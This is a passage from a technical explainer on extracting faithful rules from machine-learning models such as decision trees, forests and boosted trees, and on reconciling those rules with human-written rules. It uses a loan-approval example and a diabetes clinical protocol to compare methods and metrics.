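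The boosted loan model described earlier refuses the applicant with an income of 25, whose total is 0. If the program fixes only I ≤ 30, the first tree contributes −1, since it gives +1 only for a higher income and a repaid loan. The second tree contributes at most +1, so the total cannot exceed 0 and the model still refuses. The extracted rule is therefore "if I ≤ 30, then refuse", which is the same as the employee's rule.

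Tree-specific reasons can also include unnecessary conditions. For example, the model refuses an applicant with an income of 40, no repaid loan and no permanent position, with a total of −2. The model never grants a loan without a permanent position, so "PP = 0" alone is a sufficient reason. But with only that condition fixed, the first and second trees can each reach +1, for a sum of 2. No applicant could reach both maxima, because the first requires an income above 30 and the second an income between 20 and 30. The program treats the trees separately, so it does not account for this conflict and has to add either R = 0 or I > 30 to bring the sum of the maxima down to 0.

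A faithful rule guarantees the class but not the model's confidence in it. This model gives applicants without a permanent position totals between −3 and 0, or repayment probabilities of about 5% to 50% if the positive class means repaying. The rule "if PP = 0, then refuse" covers all of them, including the borderline cases. Chagas and colleagues extend abductive explanations to the model's confidence, which would help someone who wants to defer to the model only when it is confident.

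### Shorter rules with exceptions

If a faithful rule is too long to use, allowing a few exceptions can shorten it. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) tests this on naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate evidence from each feature. On 200 instances from a census dataset with 13 features, faithful rules had 6.8 conditions on average. The shorter rules had 3.9 conditions and an average precision of 96.9%, where precision is the share of cases meeting a rule's conditions that get the same prediction. On a mushroom dataset, the average fell from 10.3 conditions to 4.8, with a precision of 96.2%.

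The shorter rule may be easier to discuss with an expert, but it should be reported with its precision. If it conflicts with a human-written rule, the conflict may occur only in the 3% of cases where the model does not follow the extracted rule. A program should therefore query the model on the disputed cases before anyone tries to correct the model.

### Methods that only query the model

Logical methods exist for neural networks and other models not made of trees, but they may not scale to large models, so many people use methods that need only the predictions. In *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, Burkart and Huber (2020) distinguish between generating an explanation directly and fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original.

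Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, generates a rule directly. It fixes a few of the instance's characteristics, varies the others at random and queries the model on the resulting cases. It adds conditions until it estimates that the prediction stays the same in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The estimate applies to cases like those sampled, which may differ from the applicants a bank sees.

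LORE, by Guidotti and colleagues (2019), fits a local surrogate. It creates artificial cases near the instance, has the model label them, and trains a small decision tree on the labeled cases. The instance's path through the tree is the extracted rule, and paths to the other class show what would have changed the decision. LUX, a more recent tool, also trains a small tree on cases near the instance. PHAR (2025), designed for time series, turns numerical scores for each feature's influence into rules with intervals.

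A global surrogate approximates the model across all inputs, so one tree or rule set supplies a rule for every prediction. The TREPAN algorithm (1995) builds such a tree, using tests that are true if at least m of n listed conditions hold. To compare a "two of three" test with a human rule, a program has to split it into three ordinary rules, one for each pair of conditions. GLocalX (2021) instead merges many local rules into one global set.

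The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases on which it agrees with the original model. A surrogate with high overall fidelity can still have a leaf where it is often wrong, so an extracted rule should be judged by the fidelity at its own leaf. Even a rule proved correct for the surrogate can still be wrong for the original model. Audemard and colleagues computed shortest sufficient reasons for the linear models that LIME, a widely used explanation method, fits near an instance. These reasons were provably correct for the linear models, but not for the forests that the linear models approximated.

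Reading a model's internals does not ensure faithfulness either. Takemura and Inoue's earlier method (2024) mined rules from the structure of tree ensembles, but Takemura and colleagues acknowledge that its explanations lack logical guarantees.

### How a local rule fails elsewhere

Suppose a program that cannot read the credit tree explains the tree's decision for the applicant with an income of 40, a permanent position and no repaid loan. The program samples artificial applicants with incomes between 35 and 45. In this range, the credit tree grants a loan to anyone with a repaid loan or a permanent position, so a small surrogate might split on the permanent position first. The extracted rule would be "if PP = 1, then grant", which is correct for every sampled case.

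The rule is wrong for an applicant with an income of 15 and a permanent position, whom the credit tree refuses. The tree refuses two of the six kinds of applicant the rule covers. The employee would refuse both as well, so the rule would make the employee and the model appear to disagree where they agree.

The rule would be true if it included the range of incomes from which the program sampled. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) observe that local methods typically leave this range out of the final rule, which encourages people to apply the rule too widely. The range is also hard to display when there are many features, and a different but equally plausible range can produce a different rule for the same instance.

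Bobek and Mozolewski measured how often local rules contradict each other. They used LUX to extract one rule per instance, then compared each instance's rule with those of its k nearest neighbours. Two rules count as contradictory if they predict different classes and overlap by at least 1%. They measured overlap as Krukrubo and colleagues did, but counted only nearby cases. Each contradiction adds the overlap multiplied by a weight, which depends on the similarity of the rules' features and the rules' confidence. An instance's score is the average over its k neighbours.

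To reduce the contradictions, they narrowed rules that were too general. When two rules contradict each other, the program trains a single-split decision tree on the cases both rules cover. It then adds the resulting condition to one of the rules, provided that rule still covers the instance it is meant to explain. They tested this on six datasets with 1,350 combinations of settings. The average score fell by 10.58%, ranging from 5.68% on sonar data to 13.47% on iris flowers. The F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, rose by 0.12%, practically no change.

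About nine-tenths of the measured contradiction therefore remained. A model gives each case only one class, so if two extracted rules assign different classes to the same case, at least one of them must be unfaithful to the model. Rules that don't contradict each other can still be unfaithful, because every rule could be wrong about cases that no other rule covers. Bobek and Mozolewski also calculated the F1 score against the true labels rather than the model's predictions, so it does not show whether the narrowed rules describe the model any better.

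In their second test, the researchers compared LUX's rules for a random forest with an existing rule base written by experts. The forest recognised the operating state of a coal-mine shearer, a machine that cuts coal from the seam. When an extracted rule contradicted an expert rule, the program could narrow only the extracted one. The contradiction score fell by 68.99%, from 0.0297 to 0.0092, and the F1 score improved by 15.31%.

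This is a good result for anyone who wants accurate rules that respect the experts' knowledge, but it carries a risk for reconciliation. If the forest disagrees with the experts on some cases, narrowing the extracted rule hides the disagreement without changing the forest's predictions. It is therefore safer to query the forest on the disputed cases first and narrow the rule only if the forest does not follow it there.

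### Asking about groups of cases

The methods so far explain one fully described instance at a time. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that also accepts partial descriptions and background knowledge. The user writes these as linear constraints, which are equations or inequalities between weighted sums of features. The tool turns each path of a decision tree into constraints of the same form and uses a solver to find the paths compatible with the user's constraints.

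The introductory example for REASONX is a decision tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature T₁ and the temperature T₂ that a heater adds. If T₁ is −10 and T₂ is unknown, REASONX can infer that the water is liquid for T₂ between 10 and 110. An ordinary local method would need a specific value of T₂.

The same kind of query works for human rules, since a rule describes a group of cases. The employee could enter only I ≤ 30 and ask when the credit tree grants a loan. The answer would be "when I > 20 and PP = 1", which covers all the disputed applicants at once. The user can also use the answer in another query, for example to add a constraint and see what remains.

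REASONX bases its explanations of predictions on whole decision-tree paths, so an explanation can contain conditions that a sufficient reason would omit. It works directly only on decision trees. Any other model needs a surrogate tree, and State and colleagues note that the answers then depend on the surrogate's fidelity.

### Choosing a method

| Model | Method | Faithful | Rule length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
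| Decision tree | Direct reason | yes | often has surplus conditions | one pass down the tree |
| Decision tree | Sufficient reason | yes | no surplus, but not always the shortest | polynomial |
| Random forest | Majoritary reason | yes | may have surplus conditions | polynomial |
| Random forest | Sufficient reason | yes | no surplus, but can be long | needs a solver, hard in the worst case |
| Boosted trees | Tree-specific reason | yes | may have surplus conditions | polynomial |
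| Any | Anchors | estimated from samples | usually short | many queries |
| Any | LORE or LUX | only near the instance, if at all | usually short | queries and a small tree for each instance |
| Any | Global surrogate | depends on fidelity at the leaf | depends on the surrogate's size | queries and one larger fit |

For a single tree, the direct reason is usually worth shortening, because doing so takes little computation. For a forest, it makes sense to compute majoritary reasons in several orders, keep the shortest, and use a solver if that one is still too long. If a bank has yet to choose a model for tabular data, boosted trees offer both high accuracy and rules with a guarantee.

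A rule extracted by a method that only queries the model needs a separate test before anyone acts on it. The program should draw new cases from everywhere the rule applies, not just near the original instance, and compare the model's predictions with the rule's. For the false rule "if PP = 1, then grant", ten cases drawn uniformly at random from the six kinds of applicant it covers would have about a 98% chance of revealing an exception. Finding rarer exceptions takes more cases. If 300 random cases contain none, the exception rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but only for cases drawn in the same way.

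## Comparing the two sets of rules

Comparing an extracted rule with a human rule base takes two steps. First, the program finds the human rules that cover the instance and checks whether they assign it the class that the model predicted. If the rule base has no contradictions, there are three possible results: the human rules assign the same class, they assign the other class, or none of them covers the instance.

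The program then compares the extracted rule with every human rule, including those that do not cover the instance, because the extracted rule also describes the model's predictions for other instances. It may conflict with a human rule on some of them. It may lie entirely inside a human rule with the same head, which already gives the same answer for everything the extracted rule covers. Or it may cover instances that no human rule covers. One rule can do more than one of these things, for example by conflicting with a human rule at low incomes and covering new instances at high ones. The comparison shows where the rules agree and disagree, but not which of them should change.

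### Turning each test into a consistency check

Each of these tests checks whether certain conditions can hold together under the domain theory, Th. In the table, E is the body of the extracted rule, H is the body of one human rule, and H₁ to Hₖ are the bodies of all the human rules.

| Relation | Heads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted rule conflicts with a human rule | different | Th ∧ E ∧ H is consistent |
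| Extracted rule lies inside a human rule | same | Th ∧ E ∧ ¬H is inconsistent |
| Extracted rule covers new ground | any | Th ∧ E ∧ ¬H₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Hₖ is consistent |

The lookup for a single instance is the same kind of check, with the instance's full description in place of E.

¬H means that at least one condition in H fails, so a program can test containment by negating the conditions of H one at a time. For example, the rule "if I ≤ 20, then refuse" is contained in the employee's rule "if I ≤ 30, then refuse" provided that I ≤ 20 and I > 30 cannot both hold. The domain theory rules out that combination. Without it, the program would wrongly report that the first rule covers cases the employee's rule does not.

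The test for new ground is harder because the program has to find an instance that no human rule covers. With eight human rules of three conditions each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to choose one failing condition per rule, so the search is better left to a solver. Testing the rules one at a time is not enough. If one human rule is to refuse low earners who have repaid a loan and another is to refuse low earners who have not, the extracted rule "if I ≤ 20, then refuse" lies inside neither, yet it covers no new ground.

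Whenever a formula turns out to be consistent, the assignment that the solver finds also gives the person a concrete applicant to look at.

### The credit tree and the employee's rule

Under the credit tree, five of the 12 kinds of applicant get the loan and seven do not. The employee's rule agrees with the tree on six kinds, disagrees on two and does not cover the other four.

This tree's small size makes the rules easier to compare. Under the domain theory, the tree has only six different sufficient reasons across all 12 kinds of applicant. The table shows how many kinds of applicant each extracted rule covers and what the employee's rule gives for them.

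| Extracted rule | Kinds covered | Employee agrees | Employee disagrees | Employee's rule silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If I ≤ 20, then refuse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| If I ≤ 30 and PP = 0, then refuse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| If R = 0 and PP = 0, then refuse | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| If I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| If I > 30 and PP = 1, then grant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| If I > 30 and R = 1, then grant | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

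The employee's rule does not cover the applicant with an income of 40, a permanent position and no repaid loan, so comparing predictions for this applicant reveals no conflict. As shown earlier, this applicant has two sufficient reasons, and only the broader one, "I > 20 and PP = 1", conflicts with the employee's rule. The check Th ∧ E ∧ H detects that conflict because I > 20, PP = 1 and I ≤ 30 can all hold together, as they do for the applicant with an income of 25. The narrower reason, "I > 30 and PP = 1", applies only to applicants the employee's rule does not cover.

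An employee who saw only the narrower reason could reasonably conclude that the tree fills a gap in their rules without contradicting them. The same can happen with an applicant who has an income of 40, a permanent position and a repaid loan, because that prediction has three sufficient reasons and only one conflicts with the employee's rule.

Comparing predictions reveals the conflict for two of the 12 kinds of applicant. Comparing rules can reveal it for four, but only if the program returns the wide rule for the two kinds with an income above 30. Comparing several reasons for each prediction is safer than relying on one.

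### Matching predictions that hide a conflict

When the model and the person agree on a case, even several reasons for the model's decision may not reveal a conflict between their rules. For an applicant with an income of 15, no repaid loan and a permanent position, the tree and the employee both refuse. The only extracted rule is "if I ≤ 20, then refuse", which the employee's rule already covers. The comparison therefore gives no sign that the tree breaks the employee's rule for applicants with slightly higher incomes.

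An explanation of a refusal always has the head "refuse", so it cannot conflict with a human rule that also refuses. But it can show that the human rule covers instances that the extracted rule does not, which is the case if Th ∧ H ∧ ¬E is consistent. The extracted rule does not determine the model's decision on those instances. Here they are the instances with incomes from 20 to 30, the same band in which the tree grants loans that the employee would refuse.

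The forest for $100,000 loans behaves the same way. Audemard and colleagues compare it with a rule that grants the loan to anyone with an income above 50 and a permanent position. The 33-year-old applicant with an income of 52 meets both conditions, and the forest grants the loan, as the rule requires. But all three trees vote to refuse a 22-year-old applicant with an income of 55 and a permanent position. No explanation of the 33-year-old's loan could conflict with the rule, because both have the head "grant".

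A more thorough method skips the extracted rules and searches the model for violations of each human rule. With a single tree, the program takes every path that ends in the opposite class and checks whether its conditions can hold together with H and Th. The credit tree has three paths to a "grant" leaf:

- I ≤ 30, I > 20 and PP = 1
- I > 30 and R = 1
- I > 30, R = 0 and PP = 1

Only the path that starts with I ≤ 30 is compatible with the employee's rule, so three quick checks find every applicant on whom the tree violates it. For a forest, the program needs a solver to search for an instance that satisfies H but that most trees assign to the other class, and this search can be slow. Even when it is fast, extracted rules are still useful because they also show what the model does where no human rule applies.

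The two sets of rules can also assign the same class for different reasons. Suppose an applicant has an income of 25, no repaid loan and no permanent position. The employee refuses the loan because of the income. The tree also predicts refusal, but one of its reasons is "R = 0 and PP = 0", which does not involve income. If the applicant then finds a permanent job, the tree's prediction changes to approval, while the employee still refuses. Comparing only the predictions for the original application would miss this difference.

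### Accuracy relative to a protocol

Case-by-case comparison becomes laborious when there are hundreds of rules or several candidate models, and an institution may want a single number instead. An earlier study by Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, proposes one number for predictions and another for explanations. The researchers were concerned that a model could be more accurate overall than a clinical protocol and still make mistakes the protocol would have avoided.

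They used the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which has records of 768 women aged 21 or over. Each record has eight features, including glucose level, body mass index (BMI) and age, and a label for whether the woman received a diabetes diagnosis within five years. The protocol consists of two rules taken from public health guidelines:

- if BMI ≥ 30 and glucose ≥ 126, then diabetes
- if BMI ≤ 25 and glucose ≤ 100, then healthy

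These rules cannot conflict, since no patient meets both BMI conditions. Many patients fall under neither rule, such as anyone with a BMI of 27.

Relative accuracy compares the model's predictions with the protocol's. It is the number of cases that both classify correctly, divided by the number that the protocol classifies correctly. A model with a relative accuracy of 1 makes no mistakes that the protocol would have avoided.

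A higher relative accuracy doesn't always mean a more accurate model. In the example of 1,000 past loans, the employee's rule covers 200 loans and is right about the 120 that defaulted. The model is right about 140 of the 200. Suppose those 140 include 108 of the defaults. The model's relative accuracy is then 108/120, or 0.90. If the bank forces the model to follow the rule, relative accuracy rises to 1, but the model makes 20 fewer correct predictions. The measure leaves out every case that the human rule gets wrong or doesn't cover, as Sirocchi and colleagues acknowledge, so it should be reported with ordinary accuracy.

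### Two neural networks for diabetes

Sirocchi and colleagues trained two neural networks with the same structure on the same data. For one of them, they also used the protocol to modify the loss, the penalty for errors that training tries to reduce. If the protocol gave the correct answer for a patient, they multiplied that patient's loss by 1 + α. They tried values of α from 0.5 to 4 and chose 1.5 for the main comparison, so these patients counted two and a half times as much as the others. The results are averages over 100 rounds of training and testing, each on a different split of the data.

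| Measure | Data only | Data and protocol | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 | 0.408 |
| Precision: share of diabetes predictions that were correct | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.046 |
| Recall: share of diabetes cases found | 0.599 | 0.689 | 0.001 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 | 0.001 |
| Relative recall: relative accuracy on diabetes cases | 0.873 | 0.954 | 0.001 |
| Relative specificity: relative accuracy on healthy cases | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

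Overall accuracy hardly changed, but relative accuracy rose by about six percentage points. All of the gain came from women with diabetes. Among those the protocol classified correctly, the network trained only on data missed 12.7%, and the network trained with the protocol missed 4.6%. Neither network made a mistake on a healthy woman whom the protocol classified correctly. Accuracy fell below that of the data-only network once α, the weight on the protocol, exceeded 2.

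This is good evidence that a model can stay closer to a protocol without losing accuracy, but it is less clear that the protocol's knowledge caused the improvement. The modified loss gives extra weight to the same kind of case that relative accuracy counts, so one would expect a higher score on new patients of that kind. The figures also imply that about three quarters of these cases were women with diabetes. Giving extra weight to all women with diabetes might have similarly raised recall and lowered precision, but the study did not train a third network to test this.

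### Measuring the similarity of explanations

To compare explanations, Sirocchi and colleagues first fitted surrogate decision trees to the networks. The trees had 2 to 12 rules each and matched the networks' predictions with an accuracy above 0.85. The researchers then collected the thresholds from all the rule sets and used them to divide each feature into intervals. Each rule becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each interval the rule allows. If a rule has no condition on a feature, all of that feature's intervals get a 1.

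In the loan example, the thresholds of 20 and 30 divide income into three intervals. R and PP have two values each, which brings the total to seven positions.

| Rule | I ≤ 20 | 20 < I ≤ 30 | I > 30 | R = 0 | R = 1 | PP = 0 | PP = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee: if I ≤ 30, then refuse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree: if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
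| Tree: if R = 0 and PP = 0, then refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For each instance, the program takes the row of the human rule that covers it and the row of the extracted rule, and calculates their similarity. The average over all instances that both rule sets cover is the similarity of the two sets. The study used four formulas:

- XNOR is the share of positions that match.
- Jaccard is the number of positions with a 1 in both rows, divided by the number with a 1 in at least one.
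- Dice is twice the number of shared ones, divided by the total number of ones in the two rows.
- Cosine is the number of shared ones, divided by the square root of the product of the two rows' totals.

The tree's "grant" rule matches the employee's rule in four of seven positions, so its XNOR similarity is 0.57. Jaccard also gives 0.57, while Dice and cosine both give 0.73. The tree's "refuse" rule in the last row gets the same four scores, even though the employee's rule also leads to a refusal. The rows describe only the rules' bodies, so two rules with identical bodies and opposite heads would count as perfectly similar.

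In the diabetes study, rules from the network trained with the protocol were closer to the protocol than rules from the data-only network. The differences were statistically significant for all four formulas and every number of rules. The result also held when the researchers included only patients for whom the protocol and both networks were right. This restriction removes the problem with opposite heads, and the result shows that two networks can give the same correct answers for reasons that differ in how close they are to the protocol. The network trained with the protocol also gave more consistent explanations from one training round to the next, provided the surrogate had more than five rules.

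The scores still depend on details unrelated to the rules being compared. If a third rule set in the same comparison contains a threshold of 28, the interval from 20 to 30 splits in two and each row has eight positions. The XNOR similarity between the employee's rule and the tree's "grant" rule then rises from 4/7 to 5/8, although neither rule has changed. Sirocchi and colleagues suggest weighting each interval by its length or by the number of cases in it, which would reduce this effect. The surrogates also add uncertainty because they do not always match the networks.

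### Newer measures and what they count

The first author of the diabetes study has since developed a different measure. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, compare rule sets by how much they rely on each feature and each pair of features. The relevance of a feature to a rule depends on how much the rule's error increases when its conditions on that feature are removed. For features i and j, the weight over all rules k is

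aᵢⱼ = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − pₖᵢ × pₖⱼ × qₖ),

where pₖᵢ is the relevance of feature i to rule k and qₖ is the relevance of the rule itself, which is high if it covers much of its own class and little of any other. The program scales the weights so that they sum to 100. The distance between two rule sets is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their weights.

Sirocchi and Verda compared four rule sets learned by different algorithms from the same diabetes data. A decision tree and the rules extracted from a neural network were the closest pair, since both relied mainly on glucose combined with BMI or age. The method avoids comparing every pair of rules. They propose using it to replace an existing expert system with one that relies on similar features. But all four rule sets came from data, so the experiment does not show how much any of them differs from the clinical protocol.

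This distance is also a poor measure of conflict. A small distance means that two rule sets use the same information, but they may still draw opposite conclusions from it. If both use only income, for example, all the weight in each falls on income and the distance is 0. This is true even of "if I ≤ 30, then refuse" and "if I ≤ 30, then grant", as long as both rules have some relevance in the data.

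Counting shared rules has the reverse problem. *Fuzzy Implicative Rules* (2025) measures similarity as the number of rules found in both sets, divided by the number found in at least one. The employee's rule matches none of the tree's rules exactly, so the similarity would be 0%, even though the two sets agree on six of the eight kinds of applicant that the employee's rule covers.

A description of the differences is often more useful than a score. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023) looks for a small set of rules, with little overlap, that describe where two models disagree. For the employee and the credit tree, one such rule is enough: they disagree if income is above 20 but not above 30 and the applicant has a permanent position. *VERBA* (2025) has a language model describe in words how two models differ. The prompt requires numerical ranges and forbids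 vague terms such as "high" or "low", so readers can check the description against the models' predictions.

### Disagreement where there are no data

Any measure averaged over a dataset leaves out instances that the dataset does not contain. If a bank has no past applicants with a permanent position and an income between 20 and 30, the employee and the tree agree on every past applicant that the employee's rule covers. The consistency check can still find the conflict before the first such applicant arrives, because it requires only the rules and the domain theory.

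*A New Measure for Determining the Equivalent Symmetry of Decomposed Subsystems* (2022), an earlier paper on comparing rule sets, shows how much the choice of measure matters. It presents two sets of seven rules that make the same prediction for every observation but draw the boundary between the classes in slightly different places. Comparing their predictions gives a perfect score of 1. An older measure, which counts how many observations each pair of rules covers jointly, gives 0.78. The paper's own measure, which compares the volumes of the regions assigned to each class, gives 0.98. Dividing the same regions into different rules raised the older measure to 0.97 but left the volume measure at 0.98, so the volume measure is less affected by how people or programs write their rules.

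However, the method shrinks each rule's region to the part that contains observations, so it can miss disagreements in the gaps between them. In another of the paper's examples, two algorithms learn from the same data with a single feature. One puts the boundary between the classes at 4.96 and the other at 5.56. No observation lies between these values, so the shrunken regions are identical and the two rule sets count as equivalent. Yet they would assign a new case at 5.2 to different classes. In lending, future applicants could fall in such a gap.

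Results from *NeuroRule* (2026) suggest that such disagreements deserve attention. The researchers distilled neural networks into rule sets and tested both on three clinical benchmarks. On data similar to the training data, the networks were the most accurate, and the rule sets were usually slightly behind. On data outside that range, the rule sets were more accurate than the networks they imitated, so a close match on familiar cases did not guarantee a match elsewhere.

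## Deciding whether to accept, correct or extend

To act on a difference between the two sets of rules, the person needs a policy on which side to believe.

### When the person's rules prevail

The simplest policy is to follow the human rules wherever they apply and let the model fill only the gaps. This assumes that the human rule base is consistent and reliable, meaning that every rule assigns the right class to all the instances it covers. CRIL's *Exploiting data and knowledge to predict and explain*, a doctoral project that began in 2023, aims to use reliable rules to correct a tree-based model and knowledge extracted from data to complete what people already know.

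Under these assumptions, the comparison settles what to do with each prediction:

- If a human rule covers the instance and names the predicted class, the person accepts the prediction.
- If a human rule covers the instance and names the other class, the person rejects the prediction and corrects the model.
- If no human rule covers the instance and the extracted rule conflicts with none of them, the person accepts the prediction and considers adding the extracted rule.
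- If no human rule covers the instance but the extracted rule conflicts with one elsewhere, the person has no reason to reject this prediction, but the model needs correcting where the two rules overlap.

The last case is easy to miss because the prediction itself is correct. In their 2026 slides, Audemard and colleagues offer PyXAI's correction tool for use when either a prediction or its explanation contradicts the user's knowledge.

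With the credit tree, this last case arises for the applicant with an income of 40, a permanent position and no repaid loan. The employee's rule does not cover this applicant, but it conflicts with the broader reason for granting the loan, "I > 20 and PP = 1".

In this situation, the result depends on whether the employee corrects the tree or extends the rule base first. Suppose the employee first adds "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant". The rule base then contradicts itself on applicants with a permanent position and an income between 20 and 30. Rectification keeps the model's prediction wherever the rules contradict each other, so the tree will go on granting loans to these applicants, the only ones in dispute, despite the employee's refusal.

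If the employee corrects the tree first, it refuses everyone with an income of at most 30. Above 30, it still grants the loan to anyone with a repaid loan or a permanent position. The only reason for the applicant at 40 is then "I > 30 and PP = 1", which conflicts with nothing. The employee can now add three rules from the corrected tree:

- if I > 30 and PP = 1, then grant
- if I > 30 and R = 1, then grant
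- if R = 0 and PP = 0, then refuse

Together with the original rule, they decide all 12 kinds of applicant, and the employee and the tree agree on every one.

The tree and the rule base can agree fully and still be wrong. Any mistake in the employee's rule is now in the tree, and any mistake the tree made above 30 is now in the rule base, so comparing the two can no longer reveal either. Under the policy, everything in the rule base also counts as reliable, so a mistake adopted from this tree would overrule the bank's next model. It therefore helps to record where each rule came from and to treat adopted rules as reliable only after they have passed their own tests.

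### How the policy behaves in experiments

Two experiments by Audemard and colleagues indicate how such a policy might behave, although both use software in place of a person. In their distillation study, they treated a boosted tree model as always right and corrected a decision tree whenever the two disagreed. With default settings, the decision trees initially agreed with the boosted model on 64.5% to 98.6% of test cases, depending on the dataset, so accepting the prediction was the usual outcome.

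Each correction imposed a rule extracted from the boosted model, and that rule could also settle other disagreements. On the compas data, 71 corrections settled 254 disagreements. On each of the other 12 datasets, the number of corrections was at least 80% of the number of disagreements, and on the bank data both numbers were 153. These figures are medians over ten trees. Most corrections therefore had little effect on test cases other than the one that prompted them. Rules extracted from boosted trees can have many conditions and cover few cases. A person's shorter rules should settle more disagreements at once, as the employee's rule does for two kinds of applicant, but this experiment did not test that.

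In the other experiment, Audemard and colleagues mined classification rules from training data and gave them priority over the model. The share of rules that changed the decision tree ranged from 2.3% on a dataset about divorce to 74.3% on one about biodegradation, and was below half on 12 of the 13 datasets. The tree already obeyed the other rules. The trees' F-score, a measure of predictive performance, rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on 12 datasets and stayed the same on the remaining one.

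Assuming the rules were right worked well here, but few human-written rules would meet the researchers' standard of 100% confidence. The employee's rule, for example, has a confidence of only 60%.

### Who is right in the disputed cases

If a human rule may be wrong, the person needs to know how it performs where it disagrees with the model. The earlier example of 1,000 past loans has enough information to work this out. The employee's rule covers 200 of the loans and would refuse them all.

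| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses too | 108 | 48 | 156 |
| Model grants | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The employee and the model disagree on 44 loans. The model is right about 32 and the employee about 12, so enforcing the employee's rule would introduce 32 errors and fix 12. If the two were equally good at judging disputed loans, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Most of the loans the rule gets right are ones the model would have refused anyway, so the rule's 60% confidence is little reason to trust it over the model.

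Human rules and model predictions can also agree on a bad decision. They agree on refusing 156 loans, but 48 of those borrowers repaid. Accepting every prediction that a human rule confirms would mean accepting all 48 mistakes.

The choice of policy also affects what the bank can learn later, because the bank only sees the outcomes of loans it grants. If it sides with the employee, a wrong refusal rule can stay in force indefinitely. The bank could enforce the rule but still grant a small random share of the disputed loans to keep testing it, though some of those loans would default.

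### Feedback in development, evaluation and deployment

Often there are too few disputed cases with known outcomes to decide who is right. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, suggest basing the decision on the stage the model has reached. Belief change theory studies how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives, especially if it contradicts them. Here the beliefs describe the model, and the new information is a rule a user offers as feedback.

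The description of the model consists of a list of individual cases, each with the class the model gives it, and a set of general rules extracted from the model, which may be imprecise. Rago and Martinez want revisions to lose as little information as possible. They also tolerate some inconsistency among the general rules and a limited gap between those rules and the model.

| Setting | Who gives feedback | Which side has priority |
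|---|---|---|
| Development | one user, such as a developer fixing errors | the feedback |
| Evaluation | a small group, such as domain experts | neither |
| Deployment | a large number of users | the existing description |

The employee's rule would be handled differently in each setting. Suppose the description of the credit tree includes the rule "if I > 20 and PP = 1, then grant" and a record of an applicant with an income of 25 and a permanent position, to whom the tree grants a loan.

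In development, the employee's rule enters unchanged. The recorded applicant's class changes to "refuse", and the extracted rule narrows to "if I > 30 and PP = 1, then grant".

During evaluation, either the employee's rule or the extracted rule can change. Rago and Martinez describe one option, which is to protect the recorded cases and modify only the rules. The employee's rule would then have to make an exception for the recorded applicant, for example by refusing anyone with an income of at most 30 unless they earn more than 20 and have a permanent position. If the records contained no such applicant, the employee's rule could be added unchanged, and the extracted rule would be narrowed instead. The outcome can therefore depend on which applicants happen to be on record.

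In deployment, everything in the existing description stays, and the employee's rule is narrowed to the part that doesn't contradict it. The narrowed rule refuses applicants with an income of at most 20, and applicants with an income of at most 30 and no permanent position. The tree already refuses all of them, so the feedback has no effect.

More generally, if a model's description contains a complete set of faithful rules, giving that description priority amounts to ignoring the person. Rago and Martinez intend feedback in deployment to fill gaps in the description. Their description can have gaps because it covers only known cases and whatever rules a program has extracted. But the six paths of the credit tree cover every possible applicant, so feedback has no gaps to fill.

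Even in development, the revision changes only the description of the model. The model keeps predicting as before until someone corrects or retrains it. Rago and Martinez propose tracking how far the model and the description have diverged, with a measure they call coherence. A rule is coherent with the model at a threshold τ if the class the model predicts fits the rule in at least a share τ of the recorded cases the rule covers. If each of the 12 kinds of applicant is on record once, the employee's rule matches the uncorrected tree in six of the eight cases it covers, or 75%. A bank that set τ at 0.9 would take this as a sign that the tree needs correcting.

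The stage of development is only a rough guide to whether the human or the model is right. It makes sense to distrust feedback from thousands of anonymous users, and changing a model in commercial use can raise legal problems. But a lending law that takes effect after deployment should override the model immediately, and a developer's hunch during testing may be worse than the model's prediction. When the outcomes of disputed cases are known, they are better evidence than the stage.

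### Five requirements for a revision

In belief change theory, postulates are conditions that a revision method should satisfy, however it works internally. Rago and Martinez examine five of them.

| Postulate | Requirement | Development | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The revised set gives the answer that the feedback asks for. | fits | weaker versions fit | weaker versions fit |
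| Inclusion | Nothing new enters the set except the feedback. | needs a new version | needs a new version | a weaker version fits |
| Consistency | The revised set contains no contradiction. | a weaker version fits | a weaker version fits | a weaker version fits |
| Relevance | An existing rule leaves the set only if it contributes to a contradiction. | fits | fits | fits |
| Uniformity | If two possible pieces of feedback clash with the same existing rules, the same existing rules survive either one. | fits | fits | fits |

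Success gives the feedback priority, so it suits development. It has four weaker versions. Relative success requires accepting the feedback entirely or not at all. Weak success requires accepting it only if it contradicts nothing in the set. Proxy success requires accepting at least part of the feedback, and weak proxy success allows accepting a substitute that need not follow from the feedback. Rago and Martinez consider all four versions suitable for evaluation, and all but relative success suitable for deployment.

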